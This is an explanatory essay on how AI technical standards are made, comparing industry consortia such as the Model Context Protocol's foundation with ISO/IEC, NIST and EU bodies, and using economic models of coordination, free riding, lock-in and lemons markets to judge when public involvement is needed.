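# Private and Government Roles in Setting AI Standards: Where Markets Suffice and Where Public Bodies Are Needed

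## What is an AI standard, and who writes one?

A technical standard is a written, shared specification of how to build, measure, test or manage something. Standards define the thread of a screw, for example, and how a laptop connects to a Wi-Fi router from a different maker. Governments write some standards, but most come from companies and from standards bodies, which are usually private organisations whose members draft and publish standards together. Following a standard is normally voluntary, but manufacturers do it because customers won't buy a plug that doesn't fit their sockets.

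Formal definitions of a standard differ slightly in scope. The World Bank's *Navigating the Complex World of Standards and Using Them Effectively*, the second part of its World Development Report 2025, defines standards as codified solutions for common and repeated use that several parties recognise. Unwritten habits do not count. The US government's definition comes from Circular A-119, a policy document issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. OMB (2016) includes definitions of terms, test methods, formats for exchanging information and management practices, but excludes codes of ethics. A company's published principles for responsible AI would therefore not qualify.

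AI came late to this system. Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Repurposing the Wheel*, gave two reasons. Experts had not agreed on what counts as AI, which made it hard to agree on how to measure it. The technology also changes so fast and has so many uses that a standard for one design soon goes out of date or covers very little. Kerry (2024), in *Small Yards, Big Tents*, writes that many mobile-phone standards came before the technology and made it possible, whereas AI standards follow the technology.

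### Four kinds of standard

Terminology standards define what words mean. Without a shared definition, two regulators who both demand "robust" systems may be asking for different things. The main terminology standard for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2022. In June 2026, ISO still listed an amendment to it on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, as a draft.

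Compatibility standards let products from different makers work together. The best-known AI example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. Without a shared protocol, developers need a separate connector for every pairing of application and tool, so ten applications and a hundred tools need 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and tool implements it once, for a total of 110 implementations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024. About a year later, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers, the programs that offer a tool or data source through the protocol, and listed the rival products ChatGPT and Gemini among the protocol's adopters. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to that foundation, an industry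 consortium under the non-profit Linux Foundation.

Measurement and test standards specify how to measure or test something, so that two laboratories testing the same system get comparable results. ISO/IEC 4213 covers the performance of classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "spam" and "not spam". A broader edition is in preparation. A newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers AI testing in general. Its overview has been published, but in June 2026 its part on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses, was still at the preparatory stage.

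The fourth kind consists of safety and management requirements. A safety standard sets a minimum level of protection against harm, or the test for it. A management standard sets out how an organisation must run itself. The leading AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. According to ISO, it requires an organisation to set up, maintain and keep improving a management system for AI, which includes identifying risks and assessing impacts over a system's whole life. A certificate is therefore evidence about a company's procedures, not a measurement of how its model behaves.

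The difference between measuring something and requiring a certain result matters a good deal for AI. The World Bank compares a measurement standard to a ruler and a quality standard to a mark on the ruler. For example, a test of how much a model helps an amateur make a dangerous pathogen is a measurement standard, and a score above which a developer may not release the model is a quality standard. Some company may have to give up a product once that limit is set, so competitors can often agree on the test well before they agree on the limit.

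### From proposal to publication

Most standards bodies follow roughly the same process, and ISO's is the most fully documented. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. ISO says its process starts with a proposal, which the members of the relevant committee have three months to vote on. A simple majority of the participating members must approve it, and at least five must actively support the project and nominate experts. Those experts form a working group and write successive drafts, acting as individuals rather than as national delegates. Once they agree on a draft, the parent committee's national members comment and vote on it until they reach consensus.

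OMB defines consensus as general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity, and requires a fair process for considering objections. It also expects a consensus body to be open to interested parties, keep any single interest from dominating, give due notice and hear appeals.

After the committee stage, all of ISO's member bodies have a further three months to vote on the draft. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If a committee has 30 participating members and 60 countries vote, the draft needs at least 20 votes in favour from those 30 members and no more than 15 negative votes overall. ISO publishes the standard if it then passes a final two-month yes-or-no vote with the same thresholds.

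These three ballots alone take eight months, not counting drafting. In June 2026 the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI listed 43 published documents and 49 in progress. Revision is also slow. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, a British guide, says that standards are normally reviewed at intervals of up to five years, and that AI standards will probably need replacing sooner.

Private consortia move faster than formal international bodies, but usually with narrower participation. Less than two years after MCP first appeared, its maintainers issued a version, dated 28 July 2026, that the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes as a break with the earlier standard. The World Bank observes that companies in fast-changing sectors often form private consortia because they value speed over wide participation, while formal international bodies take longer and risk weakening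 a standard to satisfy every participant.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A newly published standard binds nobody until someone with leverage adopts it. A buyer can write it into a contract, and the supplier must then comply or face a claim for breach. Governments do the same through procurement, the purchase of goods and services with public money, and they buy so much that a requirement in a public tender can change practice across a whole market. Liability also gives standards force, though less directly. If a product injures someone, a court may treat an accepted industry standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, so a company that ignores the standard risks having to pay damages.

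Law is the strongest route. A regulator can make a private standard compulsory by citing it. Kerry reports that the US Energy Department did this in 2023 with an ISO method for testing industrial pumps. A legislature can also set a broad duty and leave the detail to voluntary standards. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, for instance, mainly requires that products be safe. The World Bank considers this division of labour good practice, because a law that specified the thickness of cable insulation would be out of date once someone invented a better material.

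All these routes depend on conformity assessment, which means showing that a product or organisation meets the standard. A standard adds little to a contract or a law if nobody can check whether it has been met. Conformity assessment ranges from a supplier's own declaration to certification by an outside auditor.

### The organisations involved

The main international committee on AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and the IEC. According to ISO, it was created in 2017. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides its secretariat, and organizations ranging from the European Commission to Consumers International have access to its documents. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional association that developed the Wi-Fi standard, had also developed about 20 standards on AI and machine learning by early 2024.

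Industry consortia work alongside these bodies. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now holds MCP, is the largest consortium for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. It reported 305 member organisations in October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Others are narrower, such as the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which writes specifications for authenticating images and other media, and the Frontier Model Forum, where leading AI developers compare safety practices.

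Among public bodies, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has the longest history. Despite its name, it mostly leaves private bodies to draft industry standards and supplies measurement methods, reference materials and guidelines. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the agency introduced a programme in July 2026 that grades AI models on exclusive data. NIST also joined the Agentic AI Foundation that year as an associate member, with the same status as universities and non-profits.

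The US government's specialist centre for AI testing and standards is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce. By November 2026 it had been renamed, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives the new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The centre writes guidance on methods, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for public comment on one such draft. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests and researches the most capable models; the UK government announced it in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Neither is a standards body in the ordinary sense, but standards writers may draw on their test methods.

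In Europe, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology) draft AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. Both organisations are governed through national standards bodies.

### Three national traditions

In the United States, industry leads standard-setting. ANSI, which represents the country in ISO, is a private non-profit organisation that sits above many industry-specific bodies. Congress made the government's deference to them law in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which OMB's circular implements. NIST's *Key Federal Law and Policy Documents* states that both aim to increase federal reliance on voluntary consensus standards. Agencies must use such standards instead of government-only ones in regulation and procurement, unless that would conflict with law or be "otherwise impractical". An agency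 that writes its own must report its reasons.

The exception is broad because OMB counts a private standard as impractical if it would fail to serve an agency's needs or would be less useful than another standard. The law therefore lets an agency write its own AI standard if it finds the private ones too weak, though it needs the staff to write a better one. The White House's 2023 standards strategy also claimed a leading role for government where national security is at stake. Kerry, who favours the industry-led system, warns that a broad reading of national security could erode that system.

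In the European Union, private organisations draft standards, but a 2012 regulation lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, request them from CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart ETSI. If a standard satisfies the request, the Commission publishes a reference to it and it becomes a harmonised standard, which means that a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the relevant EU law. The EU's AI Act relies on this mechanism. According to Kerry, about 20 per cent of European standards are harmonised, and the rest come from industry proposals. European bodies also borrow freely from international standards. For example, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), a Slovenian publication, is the new European edition of the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

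In China the state directs standard-setting. The Standardization Administration of China is under the national market regulator, and ministries organise the companies and experts who draft standards in each sector. A law in force since 2018 makes standards compulsory where they concern health, safety, state security or basic economic and social needs. Other standards are only "recommended", and associations and individual companies may write their own. A 2021 national strategy calls for government and the market to drive standards equally, though under the Communist Party's overall leadership.

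Company engineers do much of the drafting in the US, the EU and China because they know the technology. The three systems differ in the power public officials have over the result. A US agency can decline to use a private standard, the European Commission can withhold the legal benefit from one, and Chinese government departments supervise the drafting itself.

### Why a useful standard may never appear

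Some standards repay whoever funds them and others do not, and a few terms from economics help explain why. Suppose a street lamp for a dark lane with ten houses costs $600, and each household would pay up to $100 for it. Together they value the lamp at $1,000, but no household will buy it alone, because it would be paying $600 for a benefit worth $100.

The lamp is a public good because many people can use its light at once and nobody can easily keep non-payers from walking under it. Each household is therefore tempted to free ride, which means enjoying the light while the neighbours pay for it. The lamp also has what economists call externalities, which are good or bad effects on people who have no part in the purchase. A visitor avoids a fall, while a neighbour across the field loses a view of the stars. If the lane stays dark even though all ten households would be better off paying $60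 each for a lamp, the result is a market failure, meaning that private incentives have led to a worse outcome than people could have achieved.

Standards share some of these features. A standards body can charge for the text, and the World Bank reports that national bodies in rich countries earn an average of 38 per cent of their income from such sales. But employers usually provide the experts' time, and a good standard also benefits companies that sent no experts. A common format for exchanging data may help an entire industry even if no single firm is willing to draft it. Externalities are a different problem. When a standard would mainly protect outsiders, such as people who live near a factory, the companies that would have to follow it may have little commercial reason to write it.

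The four kinds of AI standards are terminology, compatibility, measurement and safety. Some standards make a developer's own product easier to sell, while others mainly benefit people who would never be its customers. Which of the four kinds will companies supply by themselves?

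## When do companies agree on good standards without government?

Companies supply compatibility standards more readily than other kinds, because a product that doesn't work with everyone else's is hard to sell. The case for leaving standards to industry starts from this fact, and a simple game-theory model shows why that case is strong.

Suppose two software firms would each earn more if their products could exchange files. Each has to choose between format A, which Firm 1's products already use, and format B, which Firm 2's already use. The table gives their profits in millions of dollars, with Firm 1's first.

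| | Firm 2 chooses A | Firm 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 chooses A** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Firm 1 chooses B** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Once both firms use A, Firm 2 may wish they had picked B, but switching alone would cut its profit from $3 million to $1 million. Firm 1 has no reason to switch either, since its profit would fall from $4 million to $1 million. The same holds with the roles reversed if both use B. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Either agreement therefore holds without inspectors or fines, and the firms disagree only about which standard to choose.

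That disagreement can cost both firms money. Suppose they must choose simultaneously, without talking, and neither can predict the other's choice. If Firm 1 picks A with probability p, Firm 2 can expect to earn 3p + 1(1 − p) million dollars from choosing A and 1p + 4(1 − p) million from choosing B. These amounts are equal when p is 3/5, and by symmetry Firm 2 picks B with probability 3/5. The formats then match only 48 per cent of the time, and each firm earns $2.2 million on average. Either firm would have done better to accept the other's preferred format at the start and earn $3 million.

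Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, analyse the choice of a standard as a game of this kind and split the payoffs into two parts. In the example, each firm gains $2 million from compatibility and a further $1 million if its own format is adopted. When that further gain is small, a meeting may be enough for the firms to agree. As it grows, they fight harder. A firm may have more to gain from its own format because its customers' equipment would be expensive to upgrade, because it hopes to license its patents, or because it has a head start in building the product. Even so, companies settle many of these disputes. Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate that a typical laptop uses between 250 and 500 compatibility standards.

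### Markets and committees

Firms can settle on a format through the market or in a committee. In the market, one firm commits to a format, ships its product and hopes the others follow. This works if one firm clearly moves first, but fails if two firms commit to different formats at once. In a committee, firms negotiate before anyone commits. This makes them less likely to end up with incompatible products, but each firm can hold out, hoping the others will give in.

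Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared the two methods in a simple mathematical model. The committee was more likely than the market to reach agreement but took longer. It still performed better overall when they accounted for the value of speed.

The file-format example illustrates why. In the simplest version of a waiting contest, delay on average uses up the extra $1 million that the firms are competing for, so each can expect about $3 million. That is less than the $3.5 million they would have averaged by tossing a coin on the first day, but well above the $2.2 million they get by guessing.

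Farrell and Saloner also examined a mixture, in which firms negotiate in a committee but can still commit to a format on their own. In their model, these independent commitments improved the negotiation. The mixture is closer to real life, where engineers from rival companies discuss a draft while one of the companies is already selling a product based on it.

### How commercial stakes slow agreement

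The best evidence on how slow committees get comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that run the Internet. Its working groups adopt a proposal when they reach "rough consensus", which in practice means support from well over half of the active participants. During the 1990s the IETF changed from a small, mostly academic community into one where companies had money at stake. People from the private sector made up about half of its participants in 1993 and over 80 per cent by 2001.

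In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) used that change to measure how commercial interest affects the speed of agreement. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2012; the figures here are from the 2010 draft. Simcoe collected 2,601 proposals that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, and recorded how long each took from first submission to final revision. Simcoe measured commercial interest as the share of organisations on a group's mailing list with .com or .net addresses, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

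Commercial groups might also work on harder technical problems, so simply comparing more and less commercial groups would have been misleading. Simcoe therefore used a second type of IETF document as a control. Besides standards, working groups publish informational and experimental papers, which go through the same review but carry no endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If the standards slow down as a group becomes more commercial and the other papers do not, technical difficulty and overworked chairs are unlikely to be the cause.

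Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the control papers. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, so commercialisation added nearly eight months for a typical standard. The average in the sample was 774 days. Other analyses gave estimates between about 4 and 12 days per point, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

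The delays were longest in the parts of the Internet where innovation was fastest, such as applications, and shorter in the settled layers underneath. AI companies are now in a similar position to those application developers, because a great deal of money depends on designs that are still changing. Standards with academic or non-profit authors also had longer delays, by about five months in the main analysis, though this estimate shrank and lost statistical significance when Simcoe compared documents within the same working group. Such authors' standards may take longer because they have less to trade. A large company can give way on one standard in return for support on another, whereas a university researcher usually cares about only one or two.

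Simcoe did not try to establish whether the slower process was worse for users. Some delay may allow for better technology, and the Internet grew enormously in the same years. Private industry also deserves only part of the credit for the Internet's success. The IETF's early members were mainly academic and government researchers, and Simcoe suggests that the Internet flourished partly because they had settled many of the key protocols before companies rushed in. Farrell and Simcoe argue more generally that private companies contribute little to a standard before they can see a market for it, so very early standards depend heavily on universities and government laboratories.

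### The 2019 argument for staying out

In 2019 NIST asked the public how the US government should take part in developing AI standards. *Federal Agencies Should Stay in the Back Seat for AI Standard Setting* (Chan, Jensen and Zhong, 2019) made the clearest case for leaving the work to industry. Chan was an economist at a consulting firm, while Jensen and Zhong worked at two market-oriented research institutions, the American Enterprise Institute and the Mercatus Center. All three had practical experience with machine learning or developing standards.

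They argued that government should not get involved unless the market is failing to provide the right kind and amount of standards, and government has the knowledge and capability to correct that failure. Even meeting both conditions is not sufficient, because an agency might still do more harm than good.

Chan and colleagues saw no evidence of market failure. They pointed to SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, which had published three standards by March 2019 and was developing 11 more, on subjects including terminology, the robustness of neural networks and risk management. Five of its 15 officers were American, and no other country had more than two. The IEEE had its own series of working groups on autonomous and intelligent systems. Where the international bodies had not yet produced anything, companies and academics had developed their own standards. MLPerf, for example,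 tested how well machine-learning systems performed, while SpaceNet dealt with satellite images and their analysis. Chan and colleagues took both examples from another response to NIST, in which the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security reported that people were following these standards in practice.

Chan and colleagues doubted that any agency could know enough to set good standards. They borrowed an argument from the economist Paul David that governments have the most influence over a technology when they understand it least. Nobody in 2019 could tell which approach to machine learning would dominate, or whether graphics processors would remain the leading hardware for neural networks. Chan and colleagues thought the market was better placed to find out.

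They ended with three sets of questions for any agency that was thinking of stepping in:

1. Is there a market failure that keeps the economy from reaching the right standards? Do companies have too little incentive to write them, for example, or have they failed to coordinate and become stuck with inferior ones?
2. Does government know how to move the economy to something better? If so, what prevents the market from learning the same thing?
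3. How would government-led standard-setting correct the failure? Does the agency have the expertise and resources to move the market, and would its efforts have unintended consequences or unjustified costs?

These are good questions, but the evidence that came with them is weaker. The number of American officers on a committee suggests that American companies had a strong influence there, not that the committee was writing the standards people needed. Three published documents were also little evidence for judging a whole field. Missing standards are easy to overlook because people can only submit comments on documents that exist.

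Chan and colleagues also limited their argument to technical standards, as NIST had requested, and left out ethical, legal and other non-technical aspects of AI. That excludes much of what people now argue about, such as how much help a model may give with a cyberattack. Citing the comment against public limits on dangerous models therefore goes well beyond what they set out to defend.

Within its scope, though, the advice has held up fairly well. SC 42 had published 43 documents by June 2026, up from three. The warning about ignorance was also sensible, given how much the technology changed after 2019. It applies to private committees too, since ISO's terminology standard still lacked its generative AI amendment in June 2026. But a company can drop a private specification that is no longer useful without waiting for a legislature or regulator to change a rule.

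Economists reached similar conclusions about earlier technologies. Berg (1988), in *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry*, found the case for compulsory standards weakest where a technology has many uses and is changing quickly. AI fits both descriptions. Greenstein (1994), in *Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors*, saw no strong reason for government to help develop every standard, particularly when technology changes faster than any administrative process can respond.

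Neither Berg nor Greenstein thought that markets always choose good standards, and Berg described a useful role for government that doesn't involve compulsion. In the file-format game, a trusted outsider could settle the disagreement just by naming a format. The US Federal Communications Commission did something similar with stereo sound for television when it protected the system the industry preferred but allowed others to develop.

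Governments can also push companies toward a standard as customers. In 1959 the US Department of Defense led an effort to create COBOL, a programming language that would run on different makers' computers. IBM, the dominant manufacturer, announced that it would not support the language. The federal government, a major buyer of computers, pressed for COBOL anyway, and the American National Standards Institute approved a national version in 1968.

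### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which no government required anyone to use, is the best recent test of the argument that industry can set standards by itself. David Soria Parra proposed the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers, a colleague at Anthropic, in the summer of 2024, and the two built it over a few months.

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, still adopted MCP early. Greenstein's survey helps explain why. Companies that sell different parts of a system, such as stereo amplifiers and loudspeakers, gain when the parts work together. MCP connects AI models to tools. The maker of a calendar program wants every AI assistant to be able to use it, and an assistant is worth more with each program it can use. By adopting the protocol, OpenAI gave its customers access to tools that other people had already built, whereas a rival protocol would have started with none.

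Anthropic's ownership of MCP was the weak point, because a competitor that built on the protocol had to worry that Anthropic would one day change it to suit its own products. In the terms of the game, Anthropic still held the private prize for owning the winning format. It gave most of that prize up in December 2025, when it handed MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), the protocol's day-to-day governance would stay as it was and the transfer would keep it neutral. In the foundation's announcement, an Amazon executive described the benefit to customers, saying that developers can invest with confidence in a standard that no single vendor controls. Farrell and Simcoe describe older cases of the same strategy, such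 as Xerox researchers using a standards body to give away Ethernet, the protocol for wired computer networks.

The companies that benefit from the foundation also pay for it. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each contributed $350,000 in return for influence over its strategy, budget and approval of new projects. The total, $2.8 million, is very little for companies of that size. Free riding hardly matters when a shared benefit is cheap and valuable enough that a few large users will pay for it even if no one else does. However, the arrangement gives the largest companies the most say.

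Use of the protocol has kept growing since the transfer. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with just over 90 million in November 2025. More than 2,500 people have contributed to the project. Download counts overstate the number of users because automated systems download the same software repeatedly, but requests made through MCP have also grown. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' requests to outside tools through MCP in August 2026 were 98 times their January level.

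The way the maintainers handled a design problem is better evidence that the standard is good than its popularity, since an industry can become locked in to a poor standard. Under earlier versions, some servers had to remember a user's previous requests, so operators had to send each new request back to the same machine or copy the information to every machine. Both options became more costly as traffic grew. In the July 2026 version, each request contains everything needed to answer it, so any free machine can take it. The maintainers accepted a break with the earlier standard to achieve this. The companies that ran the servers had paid the extra costs, and some of them helped fix the problem.

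### Performance benchmarks

MLPerf, a benchmark now run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is a test case for whether industry can agree on standards for measuring products as well as for making them compatible. Buyers of AI hardware need to know how fast competing systems run, and they can't compare figures that each manufacturer has produced in its own way. A manufacturer with a fast product also wants a common test, because buyers will discount claims they can't check.

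Buyers and rivals can also catch abuse of a speed test. A buyer can run its own programs on the hardware to check whether it is as fast as promised, and rivals have a strong incentive to look for tricks in a result that beats theirs. A manufacturer with a slow product can stay out of the test, but customers may then suspect that the product is slow.

The incentives change when a test measures something that buyers don't pay for. A high speed score helps to sell a chip, but a high score on a test of how much a model would help someone build a weapon reflects badly on the developer, and most customers would never notice in daily use whether a model scored high or low. MLPerf's success is therefore good evidence that industry can measure performance, but much weaker evidence that it will put as much effort into measuring danger.

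### When industry is enough

Government can leave a standard to industry when the people who use it bear its costs and get its benefits, when others can see whether a company complies, and when a company that abandons it is worse off. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) meets all three conditions. The companies that connect models to tools pay for the work and benefit from it. A connector that departs from the protocol tends to fail the first time someone tries it, and a developer who abandons the protocol loses access to thousands of tools.

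Companies can agree on a worse standard when outsiders bear some of the cost. Suppose that in the file-format game, format A exposes the public to $5 million of fraud and format B does not. The firms' profits are the same as before, so they are as likely to settle on A as on B. An agreement on A would be as stable and voluntary as one on B, but it would leave society worse off.

Whether a firm is penalized for abandoning a standard depends partly on whether its customers notice. A firm that drops a shared file format loses customers at once, because their files no longer open. But a firm that has promised to spend three months testing each model for dangerous abilities might stop after three weeks to save money and reach the market sooner, and its customers would see no difference in the product. A voluntary standard of that kind needs someone to check that firms comply and some consequence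 for those that don't.

Private bodies can still set some safety standards. Farrell and Simcoe report that compatibility accounted for about 43 per cent of American National Standards in 2006, and that much of the rest concerned performance measurement and safety. Private bodies can do this work well when the person at risk is also the customer, or when a buyer or a court can penalize a careless supplier. A bank that buys an AI system to answer customers' questions doesn't want it to reveal their account details, and can refuse to buy from a developer who won't test for that. But the victims of a cyberattack carried out with the same model may not be its developer's customers, in which case they can't press for testing by refusing to buy.

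## What goes wrong when standards are left to the market?

Markets fail to supply good standards for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. *The Economics of Standardization* (Swann, 2010), a report for the UK government's business department, sorts the causes of market failure into four groups: economies of scale, buyers who know less than sellers, externalities and poor coordination.

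Like Chan and colleagues, Swann wants proof of a market failure before government steps in. Evidence that a standard is profitable doesn't help the case for a subsidy, because companies will normally pay for a profitable standard themselves.

Economies of scale are the mildest of the four problems. Drafting a standard is expensive, while an extra copy costs almost nothing. To pay for the drafting, standards bodies charge more than the cost of copying, and some small firms go without the standard. Swann suggests charging different customers different prices. Committee work has a similar fixed cost, since a large company can employ someone to attend standards meetings and a ten-person firm cannot. Swann doubts that economies of scale alone amount to a market failure, but thinks they make the other three problems worse.

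### Free riding on drafting and testing

Companies that want a standard may each leave the work to others, just as households that want a street lamp may. The economist Charles Kindleberger discussed this problem in his 1983 article "Standards as Public, Collective and Private Goods", which Swann cites for the argument that standards have the characteristics of a public good.

Suppose five AI developers could all use a basic suite of tests that shows whether a model reveals its users' private data. The suite costs $10 million to build. It is worth $4 million to each developer and another $10 million to the public. No developer will build it alone, because it would spend $10 million to gain $4 million. If all five form a consortium, each pays $2 million and gains $2 million after costs.

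The consortium can still build the suite despite some free riding. If two of the five developers use the suite without paying, the other three pay about $3.3 million each, which is still less than the $4 million each gains. If a third drops out, the remaining two would have to pay $5 million each, more than they gain, so they would not build it. Three developers may therefore pay for a suite that all five use, which is unfair to the three.

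They could also lock out the two that don't pay. Economists call something a club good when a group pays for it and only members can use it, as with a private swimming pool. But if the consortium also shuts out customers and independent researchers, the public loses some or all of its $10 million benefit.

Clubs work best when there are few members and each has a lot to gain. Swann describes the opposite case, in which a consumer considering joining a standards committee would bear the whole cost of attending while other consumers enjoyed nearly all of the benefit. Each consumer therefore hopes that someone else will go. Some consumer groups have overcome this, and Swann's favourite example is the Campaign for Real Ale, a British beer drinkers' association. In most cases, though, organising so many people costs too much. Governments sometimes pay the travel and other expenses of consumer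 representatives and small firms, which is an inexpensive remedy when the only problem is that these groups are not represented on the committee.

Free riding is a particular problem for methods of measurement. *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets* (Tassey, 1999) explains this by distinguishing standards for an element of a product from standards that serve a whole industry. A company that controls a product element, such as a computer's operating system, can profit greatly if everyone adopts it, so companies compete hard to set these standards. Measurement and test methods, by contrast, usually favour no competitor. Chip researchers, for example, need to measure the distances between individual atoms they add to silicon, but a shared method gives none of their employers an advantage.

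Tassey calls these shared technical tools "infratechnologies" because they are a kind of infrastructure. They save money throughout an industry by reducing disputes between buyers and sellers about whether a product performs as promised, and by letting researchers check one another's results. Tassey argues that the more a technology resembles infrastructure, the more companies will underinvest in it. He was a senior economist at NIST, and this conclusion suited the agency because its job is to supply such methods. The reasoning still applies well to AI. A reliable way to count how often an AI agent exceeds its permissions would be useful to every developer and buyer, but would give no developer a lead over its rivals.

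### Lock-in to an old standard

Companies may also stay with a poor standard because nobody wants to leave it first. Suppose 1,000 companies use an old protocol, and each gets $1 of value from every other company it can connect with. A new protocol would double that to $2. If everyone switched, each company's benefit would rise from $999 to $1,998. But the first company to switch would have nobody to connect with and would lose its $999. A company gains by switching only once at least 334 others have switched, at which point it would get $668 from the new protocol and $665 from the old one.

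Swann cautiously calls this failure a theoretical possibility "at least". The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol escaped it in July 2026, but they had the advantage that some of the companies hurt by the old design helped replace it.

A missing safety feature could be hard to add if it is useful only once many others adopt it. Suppose AI agents had no standard way to show a website whom they were working for. Developers would gain little from adding identification until many websites checked for it, and websites would gain little from checking until many agents carried it. Both sides might wait for each other indefinitely, even if both would prefer that agents carried identification.

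The remedy is to get enough users to switch together. This doesn't require subsidizing every user or legally banning the old standard. In the protocol example, a large customer could get 334 companies to switch, and the rest would then follow in their own interest. A standards body or a government could also announce a date for the change.

Careful drafting can make lock-in less likely. Tassey notes that standardisation makes an existing technology more efficient but can keep it in use for too long by discouraging investment in its successor. As with the law on cable insulation, standards that specify a design do more of this damage than those that specify a level of performance. A rule that an AI system must resist a certain attack in 99 per cent of trials, for example, would leave developers free to invent a better defence.

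Outdated standards also need to be removed, but few companies have a reason to spend engineers' time on a document they have already stopped using. Swann's 2000 report compared this removal to pruning fruit trees, and the 2010 report adds that it may not happen satisfactorily without a public agency.

### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Poor products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 with the example of used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is a "lemon" and the buyer does not. Buyers of AI systems face the same problem. A hospital that wants software to summarise patients' records can watch a demonstration, but it can't easily find out how carefully the developer looked for rare and dangerous mistakes.

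Suppose three vendors each have one such system to sell. The table gives each vendor's cost and what its system is really worth to a hospital, in thousands of dollars.

| Testing before sale | Cost to vendor | Worth to a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 |
| Moderate | 45 | 60 |
| Thorough | 70 | 90 |

If hospitals could tell the three systems apart, all three vendors could sell, and buyers and sellers together would gain $45,000. Hospitals that can't tell them apart will pay no more than the systems' average worth, about $57,000. The thorough vendor can't cover its costs at that price and leaves the market. The average then falls to $40,000, and the moderate vendor leaves too. Only the untested system remains, and the total gain shrinks to $10,000.

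A minimum standard can reverse this. If a rule bars the untested system, hospitals will pay up to $75,000, the average value of the two that remain. Both vendors can sell at that price, and the total gain rises to $35,000. A stricter rule that required thorough testing would leave only one vendor, and the total gain would fall to $20,000.

Leland's *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979) works out the general version of this argument, with doctors as a natural example. In the model, as the blog Healthcare Economist explains it, sellers' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and better sellers need a higher price to stay in the market. If the best seller who stays has quality q, the average is q/2. A minimum standard L removes everyone below it. Average quality rises to (q + L)/2, so customers get better service, but the number of sellers falls from q to q − L, so fewer customers are served.

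Leland found that the trade is worthwhile in several cases. A minimum standard helps most when buyers care a lot about quality and don't cut back much as prices rise, and when quality is cheap to provide. Hospitals buying AI software probably meet the first condition. The third is more doubtful, because testing an AI system thoroughly takes a lot of skilled work.

Leland concluded that an industry choosing its own minimum standard would probably set it too high, because keeping some sellers out lets the rest charge more. In the three-vendor example, the thorough vendor sells for $75,000 and makes $5,000 under the moderate rule. Under the strict rule it sells for $90,000 and makes $20,000, so it would vote for the strict rule even though the total gain is lower. The untested vendor would vote for no rule. In Healthcare Economist's account of Leland's model, professional groups set the minimum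 either too high or too low. The Cato Institute's *The Regulation of Health Care Professionals Other than Physicians* (1992) cites studies suggesting that self-regulating professions may set excessively high standards or raise their members' incomes at consumers' expense.

In Leland's model, poor quality hurts the customer, who will pay more to avoid it, so the industry profits from a higher minimum standard. But when poor quality hurts other people, a higher minimum raises costs without bringing in extra revenue, so the usual worry that AI companies will set safety standards too low still applies. The same industry could therefore set needlessly strict rules where they keep out cheap competitors and weak ones where they would protect people other than its customers.

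In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger reexamined Leland's argument and agreed that lemons markets are common, but rejected the idea that a lemons market is enough by itself to justify a minimum standard. Much depends on whether better sellers have higher costs. If they have lower costs, a falling price drives out the worst sellers first, and the market improves on its own. Better AI developers could have higher or lower costs. Careful testing costs money, but a large developer can spread that cost over millions of customers, so the developer with the best tests may also have the lowest cost per customer.

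Giving buyers better information is often a better remedy than a ban. Swann lists guarantees, sellers' reputations, independent inspectors and certification as ways to do this. In the example, a trustworthy label on each system would let all three vendors sell and would restore the full $45,000, including the amount from selling to a hospital that knowingly wants the cheap version for unimportant work. Leland also acknowledged that certification would probably be better than licensing.

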